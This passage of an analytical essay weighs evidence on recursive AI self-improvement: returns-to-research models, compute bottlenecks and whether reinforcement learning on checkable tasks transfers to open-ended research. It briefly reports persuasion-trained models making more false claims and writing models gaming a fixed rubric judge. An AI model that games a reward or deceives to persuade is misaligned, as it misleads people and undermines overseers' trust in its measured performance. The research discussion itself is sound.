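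The chess example is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic. But Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. Good and Chalmers offered hardly any measurements, and an argument that each system could build a better one does not establish how λ compares with β.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that improvements get harder to find but argue that a growing number of AI systems doing research could find them faster still. They estimate that the returns ratio is between 1 and 4, based on how quickly software improved compared with how quickly research inputs grew. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists estimates by other researchers and another by Davidson. The central estimates are 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision,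 and 1.89 for language models. The range of uncertainty includes 1 for all of these except language models.

These figures provide some of the evidence that Thorstad says the growth assumptions lack, though that evidence isn't very firm. They don't address his point about slow parts of the research process, because the standard equation assumes that AI can do every part of it.

### Why cheaper AI labour may not be enough

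Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, drops that assumption. He points out that the standard equation treats many weak researchers as a perfect replacement for one strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest.

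In his model, progress in AI helps research in two ways. Gains in capability increase the share of tasks AI can do. Gains in efficiency let each unit of computing do more work on the tasks AI can already do, and he counts better work on those tasks as efficiency too. A self-sustaining acceleration with fixed computing and a fixed number of people requires both of these conditions:

- Efficiency: λη > β
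- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

As before, λ is the benefit of extra research effort and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A now stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, the work done per unit of computing rises by η%, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If η = 1, the efficiency condition is λ > β, the condition for an explosion in the standard equation.

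The capability condition is there because people remain scarce when AI labour is cheap. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed its human-only level by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, the maximum speedup is tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it is about 370-fold. In either case, further efficiency gains soon add almost nothing unless AI also learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Thorstad's bottleneck therefore slows the loop only if the human share of the work shrinks too slowly.

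Greater AI capability alone isn't enough to keep research from slowing. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run AI equivalent to 9,000 more. If the AI learns to do nearly every task but doesn't become more efficient, the company still has the equivalent of only 10,000 workers, now spread across more tasks. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find.

### A near tie

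Tadepalli estimates whether each condition holds by using a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort. He measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared. He pools four estimates of efficiency growth to get about 2.5-fold a year. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

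Those four estimates disagree widely. Dividing each by the growth in staff gives the ratio it would imply on its own:

| What became more efficient | Growth a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Pretraining a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training a system to recognise images | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
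| Training a language model, counting only gains that do not depend on its scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The very low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 but attributed all except a factor of about 2.6 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. This matters for a loop with fixed computing, because an innovation that helps mainly when training runs keep growing may stop producing gains once they stop growing.

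To estimate the ratio for capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, because he has no list of all the tasks in AI research. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people started with half of the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. His estimates give a ratio of 3.45, well above 1.

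That margin depends on uncertain assumptions. METR designed its tasks to test software skills, so their mix of lengths may differ from that of real research. If research includes many more long tasks, at the extreme of the range Tadepalli considers, the ratio drops to about 1.4. If doing more of one task also cannot make up at all for doing less of another (σ = 0), it drops to about 0.5. He also assumes AI can do any task shorter than its time horizon, although it has only a 50% chance of success at tasks of that length.

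Tadepalli sampled his six uncertain inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

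His model leaves out two important possibilities. AI might become better than any person at choosing what to research, which could make the loop stronger than he calculates. Research might also run short of computing power for experiments, which could make the loop weaker.

### Can researchers replace computing?

AI companies use a great deal of computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes one estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. If a large supply of AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments, the loop may fail even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

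Economists describe this with another elasticity of substitution, between labour and computing. Suppose the two are equally important at first and a company then gets 100 times as much research labour with the same computing. If the elasticity is 0.5, its research output less than doubles. If the elasticity is 2, its output rises 30-fold. Companies' choices should offer some evidence of the true value, because a company that can easily replace one input with the other will buy more of whichever gets cheaper.

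*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses changes in relative prices this way. Its estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, so they don't settle the matter. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows how large an experiment has to be. If a small model is enough to test an idea, a fixed stock of computing allows plenty of tests. If the test has to be nearly as large as the latest training run, experiments get more expensive as models grow, and extra researchers spend more time waiting.

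Whitfill and Wu returned to the question in 2026 with Tom Cunningham and six other economists, and suggested some ways to answer it. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The managers would be guessing, but their guesses would be better informed than anyone else's.

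### From capability to research productivity

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the strength of the whole loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as people and computing. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1: the returns ratio, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of software efficiency on capability.

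They use a returns ratio of 1 because they estimate that both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. At that ratio, each tripling of efficiency must triple research effort to keep progress at the same pace. They link efficiency to capability using Epoch AI's finding that tripling effective compute raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. Those 7 points must therefore make research three times as productive, a gain of about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

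The effect of capability on research productivity is the hardest of the three to measure. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much faster engineers work with AI to estimate that each point of capability has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, tripling efficiency makes research only about 1.9 times as productive, which gives the loop about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but could begin before long, because the effect seems to be growing.

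Small changes to these inputs reverse the answer. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the returns ratio to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than they assume, each unit of it achieves less, and the loop is weaker. The reports of faster work are also doubtful. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, whereas Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain for one of its models, and people may misjudge their own productivity.

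In a 2026 research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe their calibration as "very loose". They see several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI can also speed up research for only a short time. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and some parts have little room to improve. If the code that controls the chips already runs at 50% efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. The acceleration ends when the easy improvements have been made, unless AI has started to help with the rest.

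The discussion so far has held computing power fixed to isolate the effect of better software. In practice, a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues emphasise that such feedback loops can combine. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production, and *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, considers what happens when AI also speeds up research and production in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues model the strengths of the loops as adding up, so a software loop at 0.6 would need another 0.4 from money, chips and data for acceleration to continue. Including these other loops makes continuing acceleration more likely than the software figures alone suggest, but it would be slower because factories and power stations take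 years to build.

### Many agents at once

Naam is much more pessimistic. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That would put its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate 0.6. Naam calls his estimate tentative and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

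Part of his evidence is how often OpenAI's models still need help. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. That is impressive for a single task, but errors accumulate over longer projects. If a project required ten such tasks in a row to succeed, the models would complete it unaided only about 22% of the time.

In a later essay, Naam questions the assumption that twice as many AI researchers would be nearly twice as useful. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments depended only on tokens and followed a power law, these figures would imply an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take over 1,000 times as many tokens.

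The comparison probably understates AI's contribution. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so OpenAI could have had far more ideas without being able to test them. The extra tokens may also have gone into choosing better experiments, which a simple count would not show. Still, 1.6 is very small compared with 124, so measuring AI's help by tokens gives a much more optimistic answer than counting finished work.

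Naam's other evidence comes from experiments with teams of AI agents. More agents can solve many separate problems sooner, but adding agents helps much less with problems that are too hard for a single agent. On those problems, the benefit often shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. In the clearest results for large teams, he finds that each doubling of the number of agents adds at most about as much as the previous one. This logarithmic return is much worse than the standard equation implies for any positive λ.

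To see the effect, take β = 0.5, which was explosive in the table. Suppose research output is 1 at the start and goes up by 1, instead of multiplying, each time efficiency doubles the number of agents. The growth rate then changes as follows:

| Doublings of efficiency | Research output | Difficulty of progress | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
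| 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 | 0.34 |

Progress speeds up by half at first but later slows to a third of its original rate. For any positive β, such a loop would eventually stop accelerating, however slowly ideas got harder to find.

Forecasts of an explosion assume that extra agents help much more. Naam says that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to λ = 1. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.4, above the usual limit of 1. With β = 1, a λ of 1.4 gives r = 1.4 and a rapid explosion, while a λ of 0.1 gives r = 0.1 and hardly any acceleration.

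OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Naam responds to this apparent counterexample by arguing that we can't infer from the number of agents how much each additional one contributed. A thousand agents might have found the proof a few days later or not at all. We would need repeated runs with different numbers of agents to find out.

Naam's argument is weaker if AI research is mostly a large collection of separate problems. He accepts that extra agents are good at those, and Patel describes the work as trying out many ideas and keeping the ones that succeed. A thousand agents can test a thousand ideas in parallel, if they have enough chips. The poor returns Naam describes matter most when progress depends on a single insight that no individual agent can reach, and he expects a self-sustaining loop to need conceptual breakthroughs of that kind. However,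 his experiments used existing models, while agents in a real loop would improve, perhaps also at dividing up work.

### Why the estimates conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by staff growth, Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much faster they work, and Naam looks at the results of using more tokens and agents. All of them compare AI's help with the growing difficulty of research, but someone can write code three times as fast and still wait as long for an experiment to finish.

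Most of the data also describe research that people did while computing was growing rapidly. Applying them to a future in which AI does the research with a fixed stock of computing means assuming that the same relationships will hold. The historical figures may be too low if companies can easily make up for limited computing with better ideas, but they are too high if past progress depended on ever larger training runs. Better data from the companies could narrow the range considerably, especially data on how much computing their AI researchers use and how fast their software efficiency is growing.

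Even perfect data on returns over a limited range could not settle whether there will be an explosion, in which AI capability, A, would grow without limit by a fixed date. Ord points out that the standard equation assumes the speed of progress is a fixed power of A, and this assumption already determines whether an explosion occurs. If the speed is some other function, f(A), the answer depends on the whole curve, specifically on whether the total of 1/f(A) over all future levels of capability is finite.

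For example, suppose the speed of progress is A log A. A 1% increase in A then always makes progress more than 1% faster, so every measurement would seem to confirm that A will become infinite at some date. In fact, A would grow faster than exponentially but always remain finite. It is just as easy to miss a coming explosion. A loop might run at r = 0.75 for years because people still have to do one task that AI can't, then jump to r = 1.25 when AI learns to do it, with no sign of the change in earlier measurements.

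Ord still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against. But estimates close to the threshold, as several of these are, provide only weak evidence because a small error could change the conclusion. At kt = 1 in the first table, efficiency had grown 3.2-fold in the case that later blew up and 2.4-fold in the case that never did. An error of about a third in measuring software efficiency would be enough to confuse the two cases.

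## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to other work

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends partly on whether the skill AI systems gain from checkable tasks carries over to work a computer can't score, such as deciding what to investigate.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that has already learned from text writes several attempts at a problem, often 16. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program then compares each attempt with the others:

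advantage = reward − average reward for the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. It then repeats this with thousands of other problems.

The model can learn without being shown a solution, but some of its attempts have to succeed. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries would succeed at least once in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts.

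Sceptics suspect that training on checkable tasks mostly makes a model more reliable at checkable tasks it could already do. Optimists expect the model to learn habits that help everywhere, such as checking its own work. Patel's analogy between mathematics and AI research relies less on such carryover, because he thinks developers can score much of AI research too.

### What sets the ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far this training can take a model. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

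R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Two hypothetical training methods both start at 20% and have B = 2. The fast one has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 70% and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours.

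| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 52% | 45% |
| 4,000 | 58% | 60% |
| 8,000 | 59% | 67% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 69% |

A developer who compared the two training setups at 2,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. Training on more problems at a time had the same effect.

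Some surprisingly mundane changes also raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a better formula for turning rewards into updates also raised it. A much larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the training compute. Many other choices, such as how to rescale the rewards, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

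With the best combination of methods, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. This is good evidence that performance ceilings exist, but each ceiling is specific to a particular model, method and set of problems. If more precise arithmetic can add nine points, a plateau may be due more to the engineering than to a limit on what a machine can learn.

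Their main test also used 1,000 problems from the same collection as the training problems, so it is weak evidence about other fields. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves predict performance in other fields. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of computing power used) to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly identical. After that, the results of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those of a model trained on mathematics and code flattened out as the S-curve predicted. The forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

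### Does training widen what a model can solve?

A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems, or only that it solves the same problems more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

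1 − (1 − p)^k

A model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before training, then solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second after training. Its average success rate on the first try would rise from 16% to 45%. But with 200 tries at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 98% chance of solving the second, which the trained model could no longer solve.

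Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better on the first try, but the base models (the same models before this extra training) solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of tries. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one run, first-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 tries fell. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Wu and colleagues' earlier results with Mistral-7B suggested the same pattern.

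Given enough tries, a base model might reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. They concluded that the training cannot give a model abilities that its base model lacks, though copying a stronger model's worked solutions can.

The best-known reply is "ProRL", by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), who suspected that other researchers had stopped training too early. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, this uncovered solution strategies that the base model did not have. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected instead, according to Cheng and colleagues, that the comparison can change if one marks the reasoning as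 well as the answer. Yue's team did mark some reasoning by hand, but only for a few problems.

Cheng and colleagues found that training can either narrow or widen the range of problems a model can solve. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, as Yue's team had reported, the models did better on the first try but solved fewer problems within 1,024 tries than before training. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model could rarely solve, Qwen's first-try success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Training seems to widen a model's range mainly where the base model is very weak.

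Qwen answered 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after training, and the average number of strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model usually ran a binary search.

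This doesn't prove that training created those strategies, because the base model may already have used them, but rarely. If it uses a strategy 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that the strategy won't appear in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing only how often a model uses each existing strategy can widen or narrow the set of problems it solves in a given number of tries.

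The distinction between new and rare abilities matters less for self-improvement than it seems to, because raising a success rate from one in 1,000 to one in two is very useful either way. A model that finds a proof once in 1,000 tries is already useful if a checker can pick out the good attempt. Without a checker, the user has to rely on something close to the first try. Fields without checkers therefore have the most to gain from better first tries, but this training can't be applied to them directly.

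### What carries over from mathematics

Cheng and colleagues also tested their models on tasks far from mathematics. Qwen and Gemma had trained on identical problems, yet on many of these tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task. Their explanation is that training makes a model use certain strategies more often across all tasks. This helps on tasks where those strategies work and hurts when they displace the strategies a task needs.

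Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a cleaner experiment on open-ended conversation, where no checker exists. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each. They varied only the source of the prompts and the type of reward, which came either from a checker or from a "reward model", a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. These are some of their scores, in percent:

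| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics clearly helped with conversation, but the benefit was limited. More such training would probably not have closed the gap, because another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two conversation tests.

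The last row has a more surprising result. A model trained only on chat requests, without ever seeing a reference answer, did almost as well at mathematics and coding as one trained on mathematics. It fell slightly behind on the hardest competition problems. So training on checkable tasks may not be as special as either side assumes, at least for a small model.

There are two reasons for caution about the conversation scores. The starting model had not been trained to behave as an assistant, so almost any training might have helped it answer requests sensibly. Another language model also judged the conversations, so the scores reflect its estimate of what people would prefer. However, Yin and colleagues found that the advantage of chat training persisted when they adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

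### Training without a checker

If skill on checkable tasks doesn't carry over well enough to other work, developers need a substitute for the checker when training models on that work. Goodhart's law applies to any such substitute, so training can raise the model's score without improving its work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained to write without a reliable reward tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, which people call "AI slop".

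In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories that a judge scored against a fixed rubric, or list of criteria. The scores climbed steadily towards the maximum, but the stories stopped getting better after a few hundred training steps.

The remedy relies on a good story often being easier to recognise than to write. A frozen copy of the original model compares the trained model's stories two at a time and picks the better one on a single criterion. A story's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, a new criterion joins the list and receives half of the total weight, while the older ones share the other half equally. This gives the trained model less time to find tricks that satisfy any one criterion.

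With this method the stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred them to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time. The method also raised scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, by 14.6%. A model can evidently improve at writing without a checker, new data or a better teacher.

It is less clear how far the method can go. The small model's new stories beat its earlier ones 70% of the time, but that doesn't mean they are good. On one of the writing tests, the original model scored 77.0, and the new method raised that to 80.9, only slightly more than the 80.3 reached with the fixed rubric. The judge also never improves, and the stories may eventually differ in ways it can't detect. Motwani and colleagues themselves say that the gap between checkable and open-ended fields has widened as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning.

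### Two unpublished research questions

Small models can help explain how training works, but studying what the strongest systems do at work requires testing those systems directly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was built to handle.

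Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, extra credits for renting chips, and full web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

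The agents went wrong mostly through poor judgement. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results disappointed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Neither agent used even half of its model credits.

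The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They had access to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. This reviewer raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that can recognise good research could supply the missing reward for training. But both papers in the test deserved rejection, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Someone would have to test the reviewer on good papers as well.

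Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue elsewhere that AI is a normal technology, are among the study's many co-authors. We also don't know how a capable human outsider would have done in six days, when the original authors had spent months. Still, the reviews describe basic faults that are hard to attribute to prejudice. When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

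The team also admits that nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development is open-ended research. If most of the work instead consists of improving a known score, agents like these could speed it up a great deal despite their poor judgement.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

AI's work in mathematics advanced quickly in 2026. In February, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that such proofs were hard to verify without experts. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and it later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Anthropic and Google have also reported progress, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

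On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. They include claimed solutions to famous problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

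Outside experts had not confirmed most of this when it appeared. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are only 2.4% of the 722 papers, but mathematicians need much longer than a day to read that many. OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The proofs without a Lean version may contain errors that nobody has found.

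Even a Lean proof leaves some things for people to check. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for its solution to the Millennium Prize problem about fluids, Navier–Stokes, does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results, including a 1,147-page proof about another Millennium Prize problem. It has so far shown that proof only to a committee of physicists.

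The mathematics model was newer than the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which may partly explain why it did so well and they did so badly. It also worked on problems that people had already stated precisely and that a valid proof would settle, while the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

OpenAI could also choose what to publish. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems it tried. At that rate, two attempts would both fail 82% of the time. The problems are far too different for a direct comparison, but the calculation shows that hundreds of successes and two failures are less contradictory than they look. A company can tolerate failing on 3,600 problems when proofs are easy to check, but it could not have experts spend days reviewing each of 3,600 bad research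 papers.

The writing was poor in both cases. Mathematicians found many of the AI companies' papers almost impossible to follow, and one reviewer in the research study called the agent's paper "dense and heavily hedged". A proof checker doesn't reward clear explanation, so training with one doesn't directly teach a model to explain clearly, and any skill that carried over from proofs to prose wasn't enough to make these papers readable.

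### Persuasion, computer use and laboratory biology

Researchers can't check persuasion the way they check a proof, but they can measure it by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues did so in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, the newest from early 2025. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive. One training method used a reward model trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims, as one would expect if the reward measures only persuasion.

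AI systems have quickly become better at using computers. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, tests them on tasks like editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. When the benchmark launched, the best system completed 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for people. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a revised version. A script checks the result of each task, so developers can train directly on similar tasks. Computer use improved because somebody made it checkable, and its progress is therefore little evidence of whether skill carries over to work that can't be checked this way.

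The weakest results come from laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted practical biology tasks. Only 5.2% of those with AI assistance completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with internet access alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Because the participants were all beginners, the trial does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist. But it suggests that a model can know a great deal about biology without being able to help a beginner complete the practical work.

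### Which gaps newer models have narrowed

The age of the models matters when comparing these fields:

| Work | Can a computer score it? | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | Yes, if the proof is in Lean | Unreleased OpenAI model, autumn 2026 | Hundreds of claimed solutions, many still unconfirmed |
| Using a computer | Yes, with a script | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | About as good as people on one benchmark |
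| Engineering for AI research | Largely | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Completed without human help, apart from one software bug |
| Judgement in AI research | No | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Poor in both questions tested |
| Short stories | No | Qwen3-4B, a small open model | Better than before training, still improving after 1,000 steps |
| Political persuasion | Only by surveying people | 19 models, up to early 2025 | Up to 51% more persuasive after further training |
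| Helping beginners in a laboratory | Only by running the experiment | Mid-2025 models | No clear benefit |

The gaps that have clearly narrowed are in mathematics, computer use and the engineering side of research. Both sides of the dispute would have predicted this progress because all three areas offer plenty of checkable practice, so it isn't evidence either way on whether the skill carries over to other work.

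Repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models would be a better test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the study appeared, and the team plans to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If these models choose better experiments and abandon bad ones sooner, that would be evidence that skill carries over, unless their developers had trained them on similar research tasks. If they write better code but make the same poor choices, the case for a domain-specific barrier would be stronger.

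The laboratory trial also needs repeating, because a result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to what systems can do at the end of 2026. The controlled training experiments used recent enough models, but small ones, with at most 14 billion parameters in Cheng and colleagues' study and 8 billion in Yin and colleagues'. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a much higher ceiling in mathematics. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment showing whether a larger model also transfers more of its skill from mathematics to work that no computer can score.

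## What the measured curves show so far

Experiments on small models can show how a training method behaves, but not how close the leading systems are to a ceiling, so both sides turn to the record of how fast those systems have improved. That record is good evidence of the pace so far but very weak evidence of where progress will end, more because of the shape of S-curves than because of anything specific to AI.

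### Why an early curve hides its ceiling

Take three curves that start at 1 and grow at practically the same rate. One is exponential, and the other two follow the logistic equation with ceilings of 1,000 and 100. When the exponential has reached E, a logistic curve with ceiling K has reached

KE / (K + E − 1)

| Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
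| 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 |

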